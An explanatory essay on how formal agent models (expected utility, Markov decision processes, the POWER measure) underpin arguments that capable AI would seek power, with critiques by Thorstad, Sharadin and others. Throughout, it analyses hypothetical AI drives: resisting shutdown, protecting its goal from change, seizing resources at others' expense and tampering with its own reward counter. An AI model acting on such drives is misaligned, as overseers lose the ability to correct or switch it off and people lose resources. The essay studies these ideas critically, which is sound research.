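# How formal models of agents build goals into arguments for AI risk

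## What a formal model of an agent assumes

A formal model of an agent is a mathematical description of something that makes choices. The modeller lists the agent's options, scores their possible outcomes, and states the rule the agent uses to choose. Economists have long used such models for consumers and firms, and AI researchers use them to design systems and to reason about systems that don't exist yet. Since the late 2000s, several writers on AI risk have used them to argue that a sufficiently capable AI system would tend to protect itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, almost regardless of its purpose. Critics reply that the models' assumptions already contain much of this conclusion.

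### Utility, reward and belief

A utility function assigns numbers to options or outcomes so that preferred ones get higher numbers. The numbers need not measure pleasure or anything else inside the agent. Doubling them all, or adding five to each, leaves the agent's choices the same.

Most choices have uncertain results. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the option with the highest total. Take a delivery drone for which a parcel on time has utility 1, a late parcel 0.8 and a lost parcel 0:

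- Direct route, 90% on time and 10% lost: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- Detour, certain to arrive late: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

The maximizer takes the direct route. If a late parcel had utility 0.95, it would take the detour and be just as rational. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences obey a few axioms of consistency, it chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Much work on AI goes further and treats maximization as the standard of rational agency. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues dispute this step in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). The philosopher Christian Tarsney assumes maximization in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) and admits that the assumption is substantive. But Tarsney adds that it concerns only how an agent pursues its goals and is compatible with any goals.

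The usual model of a system that acts repeatedly, changing its situation each time, is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action. A policy assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected reward.

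A simple model of a cleaning robot has three states: dusty room, clean room and off. In the dusty room the robot can wait, clean or switch itself off, and cleaning works 80% of the time. Once clean, the room stays clean until the robot switches off, after which the robot stays off. The reward is 1 for every step in the clean room and 0 elsewhere, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Reaching the clean room is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. For a robot that cleans, the dusty room has a value V satisfying V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V), so V is about 8.8. Switching off is worth 0, so the optimal policy is to clean and stay on. If the reward of 1 is moved to the off state, the optimal policy is to switch off at once, though the room and the robot work exactly as before.

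In practice, developers use rewards to train a system, and the system may acquire a different goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent also acquired a goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. So a theorem about the reward function in a model does not automatically apply to the goals of the trained system.

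The drone and robot examples take the probabilities as given, but a Bayesian agent may have to learn them. It assigns probabilities to hypotheses, updates them on evidence and plans accordingly. For example, the robot might start with a 30% probability that the floor is wet and have a sensor that lights up 90% of the time on wet floors and 20% of the time on dry ones. If the sensor lights up, the probability of a wet floor rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%, and the robot plans with that figure. If its reward is fixed, this kind of evidence can change its estimate of whether the floor is wet, but not whether it values clean floors.

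### Instrumental convergence and the need for goals

The best-known account of how such agents might become dangerous is the instrumental convergence thesis in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that securing certain things, such as survival and resources, would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A final goal is one that the agent has for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so the thesis concerns agents that already have goals and are good at pursuing them. He also warns that such an agent's particular actions may be hard to foresee, since it may find means that would not occur to people.

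Thorstad finds two claims in this definition. The first is that certain things would help an agent achieve most goals. The second, which is much harder to establish, is that many agents will in fact pursue those things. He notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. A tendency to pursue power also doesn't determine how much of it an agent would seek. For example, most people want a salary, but very few want to rule the world.

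An argument for AI risk therefore needs to assume that a system is goal-directed, not just that it has a utility function. A goal-directed system behaves so as to bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances. If something gets in its way, it tries another way to reach its goal, so it comes into conflict with a person whose different aim is the obstacle. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes the worry that AI systems that pursue goals very competently will probably be better than people at getting what they aim for, so people face a serious risk to the extent that the systems' goals may differ from human ones.

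The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a longer version of the argument, which Thorstad examines premise by premise. Its first premise is that powerful, agentic AI systems will become possible and affordable. The later premises are that people will have strong incentives to build these systems, that aligned ones (roughly, ones whose goals people would endorse) will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive, and that some of the misaligned ones will seek power, to the point of disempowering humanity. The later premises are all about the systems described in the first, so they also assume that those systems are agents. Tarsney adds that, even if power is a convergent goal, the argument needs developers to find it hard to be confident, before release, that they have trained out the tendency to seek power. It also needs a superhuman system that seeks power to pose a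 catastrophic threat.

### Validity and fit

A theorem about agents is valid if its conclusion follows from its definitions and assumptions. The conclusion carries over to a particular system only if that system meets the assumptions closely enough. Validity and fit are easy to confuse. For example, we can prove that the angles of a triangle on a plane add up to 180 degrees. A triangle on the globe that joins the North Pole to two points on the equator has a larger sum, but this doesn't refute the proof, because the globe is not a plane.

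The best-known theorems in this debate are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which proves that in Markov decision processes (MDPs) with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Thorstad disputes the step from the theorem to a disaster, not the mathematics. Turner and colleagues say that their results cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs. They note that most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent, and that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They still expect the main conclusions to generalize. The proofs do not bear on that expectation, which is about how well the model fits real tasks and trained agents.

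Developers now build systems in which a user states an objective in ordinary words, a language model drafts a plan, and software carries it out and returns the results, which the model uses to revise the plan. Tarsney counts such a system as behaving like an agent. But an expected-utility maximizer must also have one stable ranking of outcomes, and we have to examine the particular system to find out whether it has one.

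A theorem can be useful even if its assumptions don't exactly fit a real system. Tarsney points out, for example, that results about infinitely repeated games are informative, although no real game goes on forever. The important questions are which assumption the conclusion depends on and whether the real system departs from it.

### Four modelling choices

Four choices can build some or all of the conclusion into a model's assumptions: what the agent's preferences range over, whether the agent is optimal, what probability distribution over goals the modeller uses when the goals are unknown, and how the modeller represents the environment, particularly shutdown.

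World-state preferences depend only on which state the world is in, at the end or at each moment. History preferences depend on the whole sequence of events, including the agent's own actions. In Grace's example, someone pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If only her location counts, she has spent money to end up where she started, but the whole sequence includes the trip she wanted. The choice between the two kinds of preference matters because Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal that extends into the future has a reason to preserve itself, since it can better serve that goal if it still exists. An agent that cared only about the manner of its present act would have no such reason. A modeller who attaches rewards to the states of an MDP has partly made this choice already, perhaps without noticing. The robot above cannot earn more for cleaning the room politely unless the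 list of states distinguishes politely cleaned rooms from others.

An optimal policy always takes the better option, however narrow the margin, and Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a common model of human choice in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the chooser optimizes. The drone's direct route has an expected utility of 0.9, against 0.8 for the alternative, so under this model it would take the direct route half the time at β = 0, about 73% of the time at β = 10, and almost always at β = 100. If staying switched on were only slightly better than shutdown for most goals, the prediction that an agent would avoid shutdown would depend heavily on β.

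When the agent's goals are unknown, the modeller has to assume which goals are likely. Tarsney tries to express pure ignorance. He treats any assignment of utilities to outcomes as just as likely as one that swaps the same numbers among the outcomes, and he excludes no region of possible utility functions. He gives zero probability to indifference between all outcomes, because he thinks a system with no preferences hardly counts as an agent. Turner and colleagues also count swaps of reward among states, but concede in a footnote that some swapped versions may be likelier than others in practice. To count goals this way for the cleaning robot, suppose a single reward of 1 is placed on the dusty room, the clean room or the off state. Staying on is optimal for two of the three placements, so "most" goals favour avoiding shutdown.

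That count depends on how the modeller divides the situation into states. Turner and colleagues observe that MDPs often represent shutdown as a terminal state, one that leads only to itself. If the modeller instead replaces the single off state with three standby modes, and lets the robot move freely among them but never back to the room, there are five places for the reward, three of them in standby. "Most" goals then favour switching off, though the physical robot could be unchanged. Thorstad uses a larger version of this model, which he calls Dreamland, to argue against the published theorem. The original three-state model also includes nobody who wants the robot off, so it cannot show whether staying on would leave anyone worse off. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when policies that seek power, in their sense of the word, tend to disempower other agents.

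### A thermostat as a maximizer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people often predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called this the intentional stance, and *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, notes that he sometimes applied it to a machine as simple as a thermostat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives an example of such an explanation, in which a thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and had a suitable belief about what closing the switch would do.

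A thermostat is easy to model formally as an agent that maximizes expected utility. The states are room temperatures, the actions are opening and closing the heating switch, and utility falls by 1 for every degree away from 65. In a cold room, closing the switch has the higher expected utility, and the thermostat closes it. Under ordinary conditions, the model predicts the thermostat's behavior without error.

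A thermostat can be modelled as an agent whose utility depends on room temperature. If someone holds a lit match under its sensor, the heating stays off while the room goes cold. The model can still explain this if we add that the match has given the thermostat a false belief. Alternatively, we can ignore room temperature and assign utility 1 whenever the switch position agrees with the sensor reading. Both utility functions match everything the thermostat does on an ordinary day, but only the first gives it a goal about the room. If the choice of utility function is free enough, any behaviour maximizes some utility function.

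The thermostat doesn't resist being unplugged in either model, because guarding the plug is not one of its two actions. If we add that action, keep the utility function over room temperature, and count tomorrow's temperature as well as today's, the optimal policy may be to guard the plug. The deduction is sound, but a real thermostat will never guard its plug.

### Three views

Writers in this debate fall into three broad camps. Bostrom, and Turner and colleagues in a more mathematical form, take the models to show that danger follows from weak premises, since an agent needs little more than a goal and the competence to pursue it to have reason to seek survival and resources. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose argument Grace sets out and answers, holds that the models assume the goal-directedness they seem to prove. Grace argues that selection pressure tends to push real systems towards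 the idealized agent, which gives some justification for using that idealization in the models. Selection pressure here means any process, such as training, market competition or self-modification, that keeps some systems or dispositions and discards others.

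## Deriving drives from preferences over world states

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made an early argument that danger follows from weak assumptions. He assumes that a system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. From this he derives several "drives", meaning tendencies that the system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. The argument applies whether the system is a neural network, a theorem prover or something else.

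Omohundro's example is a robot whose goal is to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) predicts that unless its designers take great care, the robot will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Almost all of his arguments for these predictions depend on the robot caring about how the world turns out, which here means how much chess the future contains.

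### The chess robot's drives

The robot can change its own software and hardware. A faster algorithm found today improves its play for as long as it runs, so even a small improvement can be worth a lot of effort, provided the robot values future games as well as the present one. Omohundro doubts that designers could block self-improvement. If they put the robot's code behind a barrier, the barrier becomes one more problem for it to solve. If they give it a revulsion to changing its code, it might build another machine to run the improved program, or add a new layer of software and change only that. The revulsion rules out only one way of achieving the robot's goal, so the robot looks for another. A robot that gave enough weight to staying as it is, regardless of how a change would be made, would not look for one.

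A robot that rewrites itself could also change its goal by accident. Omohundro therefore expects it to study its own design and state its goal explicitly, so that later versions, which will also change themselves, keep serving that goal. If the robot has to play both chess and checkers, it needs a way to weigh one against the other, which a utility function provides. He adds that a system wastes resources if its preferences don't fit a utility function, but this claim needs a separate argument.

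The robot will also protect its utility function. Suppose someone wants to replace chess with checkers as its goal. The robot evaluates the change by its current goal, and by that goal a future without chess is bad. Omohundro allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for the time during which its stored utility function is zero. The function might take up so much storage that the agent does better by deleting parts it doesn't expect to use. Or the agent might gain by adding a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and revealing this to its rivals, who would then have a reason to leave it alone. Even in this last case, the agent changes its utility function because the change ranks higher under the original one.

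The robot probably keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its utility depends on that count, it can get high utility by raising the number without playing. Omohundro compares this to rats with wires in their pleasure centres, which constantly pressed a button and refused food. He proposes defining utility over outcomes in the world instead. The robot then also has preferences about things outside its own memory, and the remaining arguments depend on such preferences.

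A chess-playing robot can't play while it is off, so it acts to stay on, without needing a fear of death or any special interest in itself. The same reasoning can favour self-destruction. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one may decide to destroy itself and leave control to the other. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so the robot acquires them even when this harms others. This step assumes that more resources keep producing more chess and that the robot's utility gives no weight to harm to others.

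The Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects that an ordinary chess program's goal has meaning only within its search space. Pulling the plug is not a move on the board, so the program has no preference about it. The objection is right about chess programs, but Omohundro's robot has a goal about games in the physical world and can foresee how being unplugged would affect them.

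According to *AI prediction case study 5*, the 2008 paper provides strong evidence that a generic AI design could develop these drives, but the claim that it very likely would needs more assumptions. It assumes, among other things, that developers give the system a goal about the future of the world and that this goal leaves out much of what people care about.

### Five convergent goals

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People wouldn't normally speak of a drive to file tax returns, he notes, although filing them helps most people avoid trouble. He lists five things that agents with very different goals would have reason to pursue: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He combines this list with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of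 intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent system might care only about calculating digits of pi, so people can't infer from its intelligence alone that it cares about them.

The arguments for survival and for goal-content integrity both depend on the agent having a goal that concerns the future. An agent that still has its present goal next year is more likely to act on it then. For software, Bostrom considers keeping the goal more fundamental than survival, since a program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. He also describes agents that would change their goals. Some would do so to serve their existing goals, for example by adopting a final goal of keeping their commitments so that trading partners can trust them. Another might have the goal of becoming compassionate, which is a preference about itself rather than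 the world around it.

Intelligence helps an agent choose better means, and technology lets the agent produce more of what it values from the same inputs. Both have costs, so Bostrom expects exceptions to the tendency to seek them. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent might also have a final value that requires it to abstain from some technology, even one that would be useful for its other purposes.

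Bostrom's most far-reaching claim is that even an agent that cared only about its home planet could benefit from expanding into space. It could use material from elsewhere to build computers for planning and defences for the planet. Once it could build self-reproducing space probes, launching one would be enough to colonize much of the observable universe, so expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources helped only slightly. Bostrom adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks this technology or has equally powerful rivals. But he leaves out any value the agent might place on the places it expands into. If the gain is slight, even a mild preference for leaving other galaxies untouched could outweigh it.

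### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model in which the agent makes this comparison explicitly. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action for each one from those its allocated resources make available. Fixed rules then determine each region's next state and the resources the agent gets back. Resources can include energy, matter, technologies, and whatever the agent needs to reach a distant region. The process ends when the agent chooses to halt in every region.

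The utility function scores the final state of each region, and the agent's total utility is the sum:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent chooses the feasible plan with the highest total. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, "the value of a history is the value of its final state", so buying resources and taking them by force differ in value only if they lead to different final states.

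An agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that uses some resources and eventually returns all of them plus extra, as a solar panel eventually generates more energy than it took to make. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that an optimal plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region. If the extra resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve, every optimal plan does so.

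They then extend the result to an agent that cares about the region to a limited degree. Let u be the highest total utility the agent can get from the other regions without this region's resources, and let U* be a total utility it can get from them with those resources. Let Δ be the most that the region's own state can change the agent's utility. If U* > u + Δ, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

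For example, suppose there are two regions, a workshop and a meadow, and the agent starts with 1 unit of energy. In the workshop, the agent can turn each unit into one paperclip, which has utility 1. Stripping the meadow uses 1 unit and yields 3, and the agent cannot restore the meadow afterwards. The agent makes 3 paperclips if it strips the meadow and 1 if it doesn't, so an agent that is indifferent to the meadow strips it.

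Now suppose the utility function adds an amount v if the meadow is untouched at the end:

| v | Leave the meadow | Strip the meadow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Strip |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Strip |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Either |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | Leave |

The choice changes at v = 2, because stripping the meadow provides two extra units, each of which can be made into a paperclip worth 1. The theorem gives the same threshold because U* = 3, u = 1 and Δ = v, and 3 > 1 + v only when v < 2.

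The threshold depends heavily on what else the agent can do with the energy. Suppose there is also a mountain, which takes 3 units to strip and yields 30. The agent's 1 unit is not enough to strip the mountain, but if it strips the meadow first, it can then strip the mountain and make 30 paperclips. It then leaves the meadow alone only if v is above 29. If it wants just one paperclip, the extra energy is useless and it leaves the meadow alone for any positive v. The theorem holds in all these cases but does not specify v, so anyone who uses it to predict what a real system would do has to estimate v separately.

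The extra utility also depends on the condition of the meadow, not on the agent's restraint, so if someone else were about to dig it up, a large v would give the agent a reason to stop them. To value restraint for its own sake, the agent would need preferences over histories.

An agent that cares about the state of a region can disrupt it as much as an agent that is indifferent to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show this with a toy model, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a string of symbols that are 0, 1 or disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which leaves that symbol permanently disordered, or spend a unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If a region has zero weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere to spend the energy on, the agent burns everything in the region except perhaps one symbol. If the region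 has positive weight, the agent leaves at most one 0 there and turns the rest into 1s or burns them. In both cases, people living there who wanted a particular mixture of 0s and 1s would probably lose it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that plentiful resources in space would not stop a powerful AI from stripping the region where people live, as long as doing so yields more resources than it uses. Sunlight alone delivers about 10⁷ joules a day to each square metre of land. They also argue that AI systems would not necessarily prefer to trade, since the agent in the model trades only while trade brings in more than force. They advise either not building powerful maximizers or finding a utility function with the right incentives towards the places where people live.

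Benson-Tilsen and Soares also state their model's limits. The theorems are not mathematically difficult. Literal maximization of expected utility is intractable in any realistic environment, so the model does not show which plans a limited system would find. The agent also stands outside the regions it acts on, which makes its own survival awkward to represent. A modeller could stipulate that the agent loses all effective actions once certain regions enter certain states, but the paper calls such devices somewhat ad hoc. The theorems therefore support the argument about resources better than the arguments about survival and goal preservation.

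### What counts as promoting a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects to a step that the informal arguments take quickly. He sets out Bostrom's reasoning as two premises and a conclusion: an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals; acting to acquire extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal; so almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to do so. Sharadin accepts the first premise and asks what "promotes" means in the second.

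Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in contrast to a specific alternative. On the obvious account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely, but the comparison needs a baseline. If the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, yet a job applicant may succeed by not pestering the committee. Sharadin shows that other baselines fail too. If promotion is instead relative to a specific alternative, emailing the head of department may promote the applicant's goal compared with emailing the college president, but not compared with an equally effective email to the dean.

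The premise about resources therefore has to be stated relative to an alternative. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none probably promotes almost any goal, but an agent would seldom have only those two options. Sharadin compares this to the fact that almost anyone has a reason to eat people rather than poison, which is no reason to fear them. A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but many goals don't provide one. For example, a person who wants a stick of gum right now is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

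Some philosophers hold instead that an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. If the goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, counting one more grain promotes it. Owning a galaxy does not, since it leaves the count unchanged. This seems to exclude too much, because most useful preparation also leaves the count unchanged. Sharadin acknowledges that defenders of this account typically combine it with a probabilistic one. The combined account must again specify which alternative the action is compared with.

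Bostrom had already considered very limited goals, in a footnote about an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check would help less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no other action had higher expected utility.

In the meadow example, suppose that the agent wants one good paperclip, and that the meadow's energy would raise the probability that the paperclip is good from 0.99 to 0.999. Stripping the meadow is then worth 0.009. An agent that cares about nothing else would do it, but a v of 0.01 would stop it. So limited goals can still provide a reason to acquire more resources, but a very weak one. Sharadin's argument doesn't address how strong such reasons are, though he also thinks that they are probably very weak.

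Open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, are harder for Sharadin, since more resources always seem to help. He replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. He also argues that having extreme resources is different from pursuing them, because the pursuit is more difficult and can fail more disastrously. He writes that he would happily have millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them.

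An expected-utility model can represent this risk directly. Tarsney defines a convergent goal without any notion of promotion, as something that most final goals make it rational to pursue. A maximizer compares each option with all the others, so the contrast that Sharadin asks for is already part of the model. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting 10 units of resources by a modest plan and a 10% chance of getting 1,000 by an aggressive one, and gets nothing if its plan fails. If utility is proportional to resources, the modest plan is worth 9 and the aggressive one 100. If utility stops rising at 10 units, they are worth 9 and 1. So we can't tell which plan an agent would choose without some information about its goals. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but he likewise concludes that in many situations we can't rank an agent's options by power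 without knowing something about what it wants.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends based on reasons. Arguments for instrumental convergence are about means-rationality, and an agent fails at that only if, while it has a goal, it doesn't take a means that the goal requires. Suppose the chess robot abandons chess for checkers at noon. It plays chess until noon, and after noon it no longer has the goal of playing chess, so it never neglects a goal that it has.

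The natural reply is that an earlier choice may cause a change of goal. Suppose that at eleven the robot can press a button that will change its goal at noon. It will play another 1,000 games of chess if it leaves the button alone and none if it presses it. At eleven its goal is still to play chess, and pressing the button is clearly a bad means to that goal. Tarsney makes a similar point about an agent that wants to maximize the number of paperclips. If it came to want as few as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

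This reply works for an expected-utility maximizer with preferences about the future of the world, because such an agent ranks its present options by all their consequences, including those of having a different goal later. The objection still holds for a goal that lapses when no earlier choice could have prevented it. The objection also fits how people behave. Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift. In his example, someone deciding to have a child may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now.

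The timing problem also affects the argument for self-preservation. At eleven o'clock, the robot has a reason to stay on because it expects to play chess later. If it will lose interest in chess at noon and can't prevent this, staying on past noon doesn't help it achieve its present goal. The argument therefore assumes that the goal will last. In a Markov decision process, the modeller makes this true by fixing the reward function in advance.

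## Power-seeking theorems for optimal policies

Turner and colleagues also assume that the reward function never changes, but they don't choose a particular one. They specify an environment's states, actions and transition probabilities, then ask which actions would be optimal for most reward functions. They did this partly to clarify a dispute. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. Other researchers thought such fears came from attributing human instincts to machines. The agent in the paper has no instincts, so if it tends to avoid shutdown, that is because of the environment's structure and how Turner and colleagues count reward functions.

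### Options as visit distributions

The paper's running example is a small environment with eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right, or enter a permanent state that we can think of as being switched off. Left leads through an entry state to two states, which I will call L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 indefinitely, but it must return there after one step in L2. Right leads through another entry state to R1 and R2, and the agent can stay in either indefinitely. Once the agent leaves the start, it can never return.

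By an "option" the paper means a whole course of behaviour, described by how much time the agent spends in each state. A visit distribution records these times, with later steps discounted. For a policy π, a starting state s and a discount rate γ, it is

f(π, s) = p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …

where p₀, p₁ and so on list the probability of being in each state at each step. At γ = 0.9 the entries always add up to 10. An agent that stays in L1 has an entry of 10 for L1 and 0 for everything else. An agent that starts in L1 and alternates with L2 has about 5.26 for L1 and 4.74 for L2. To get the value of a policy, multiply each entry by the reward of its state and add the products. If L1 has a reward of 0.2 and L2 a reward of 0.8, staying is worth 2 and alternating about 4.8.

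The visit distributions available from a state are the agent's options there. Off has one, L1 has two and R1 has three: stay in R1, move to R2 and stay, or alternate between them. Alternating is never the single best option, since an agent that does better in one of the two states should stay there. The theorems can leave out such "dominated" options. Two actions with the same effects also count as one option, so a second off switch does not add an option.

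### The POWER formula

Some philosophers understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value V*(s) measures how well an agent that starts in state s can do by a given reward function R. Turner and colleagues average this over a distribution of reward functions and make two corrections. They subtract R(s), because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. They also rescale the result, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

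POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that is off collects the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. An agent in R1 can settle in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward, which averages 2/3. An agent in L1 can reach two states, but it can collect L2's reward only every other step. POWER at L1 is therefore (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), which falls between 1/2 and 2/3.

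| State | Undominated options | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Stay off | 1/2 |
| L1 | Stay, or alternate with L2 | 0.59 |
| R1 | Stay, or move to R2 and stay | 2/3 |

With three lasting states to choose from, POWER would be 3/4, and with nine it would be 9/10. A state's POWER can never exceed the highest reward in the environment, averaged over reward functions. It equals this maximum if the agent can get from that state to every state in one step and can stay wherever it goes. If the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. Reversible moves therefore make little difference to a patient agent, whose γ is close to 1.

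The paper compares POWER with an older measure called empowerment, which in a simple deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a chosen number of steps. The choice of that number is arbitrary, and in one example empowerment changes depending on whether the number is odd or even. Empowerment can also give two states the same score when only one of them lets the agent choose an early reward and a later reward independently, while POWER ranks that state higher.

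An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much of it. The definition doesn't refer to other agents, so it covers much harmless behaviour. A robot that walks around a vase instead of knocking it over, as its owner would want, keeps more options open because it can't repair a broken vase.

### What "most" means

The figures in the table depend on the uniform distribution. If the only possible reward were for being off, Off would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore swap states to get a comparison that doesn't depend on choosing one distribution.

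If we swap L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, "stay in L1" becomes "stay in R1", and "alternate between L1 and L2" becomes "alternate between R1 and R2". Both are options at R1, which also has one more, moving to R2 and staying there. In the paper's terms, the options at R1 contain a copy of the options at L1. More generally, one set of options contains a copy of another if some swap of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one.

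We can exchange rewards in the same way. If L1 and L2 have a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, then at γ = 0.9 the agent can get 10 from L1 and nothing from R1. The exchange swaps these two values. The paper proves that whenever a reward function gives L1 more POWER, the exchanged function gives R1 more. The exchange never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many functions favour R1 as favour L1.

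The paper defines a reward function's orbit as the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its numbers among the states. R1 has more POWER than L1 "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members give R1 more POWER than L1 as the reverse.

That advantage can be very small, or zero. If one of the eight states has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, two placements favour L1, two favour R1 and four make no difference. If one state has a reward of 1 and another has 0.6, again with γ = 0.9, 24 of the 56 possible placements favour R1, 20 favour L1 and 12 favour neither. More placements favour R1 because of the cases in which the 1 is on L2 and the 0.6 is on R1 or R2. On the left the agent can get the 1 only every other step, which is worth about 0.53 a step, while on the right it can get 0.6 at every step.

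### The two main results

The first main result is that if the options at one state contain a copy of the undominated options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward functions, at every discount rate. If the first state also has an undominated option left over, as R1 does, it is strictly favored in at least some orbits. The theorem doesn't give the size of the advantage.

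The second result compares two actions, going left and going right. Suppose that the options after going right contain a copy of the options after going left. Then going right tends to seek more POWER, provided that the agent can't return to its present state after going left. Going right also tends to be optimal, provided that the agent can reach the states on either side only by going left or right now. This second condition ensures that swapping the rewards of the two sides doesn't change the value of a third action, such as switching off. Both conclusions again hold at every discount rate.

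These symmetries are hard to find in larger environments. A more widely applicable result covers an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future (γ = 1). Whatever route it takes, its average reward depends only on where it ends up or which states it cycles through forever. The paper proves that if there are at least three states in which the agent could stay permanently, then for any given one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else.

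This applies to every such state, including R1. Unlike those states, the off state can't be passed through on the way to somewhere else. A robot may idle in the middle of a room and then leave, but to avoid ending up off, it must never switch off. If rewards in the small environment are drawn uniformly at random, I calculate that going right is optimal for about 47% of reward functions, going left for 29% and switching off for 24%. So avoiding shutdown is optimal for about three in four reward functions, though neither direction is optimal for a majority.

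The proportion changes quickly with the number of alternatives. If an agent can choose freely among 1,000 permanent states and one of them is off, then off is the best state for about one in 1,000 uniformly drawn reward functions. The paper illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, where the player can run into a ghost at once or survive and reach thousands of other endings. The authors ignore the game's score and assign rewards to its configurations instead. Most of the resulting reward functions do not resemble the real score, but most still make it optimal not to die immediately.

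The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal policies tend to seek it, and the paper gives a counterexample. In another small environment, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east to one with POWER 2/3, yet with uniform random rewards north-east is optimal twice as often as north. POWER averages how much reward an agent could get, so a few goals with large rewards can raise it, whereas the chance that an action is optimal depends only on how many goals favour it, however slightly.

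POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Some series of choices would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say you have the power to win the lottery. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" therefore proposes a version of POWER for limited agents, which replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. In its example, one branch of an environment leads to two endings that are easy to find. The other leads to three, but the agent can reach two of them only by finding the one right action among an astronomical number. A limited agent has more power on the branch with two endings, while an optimal agent has more on the branch with three, so which branch counts as seeking power depends on what the agent knows.

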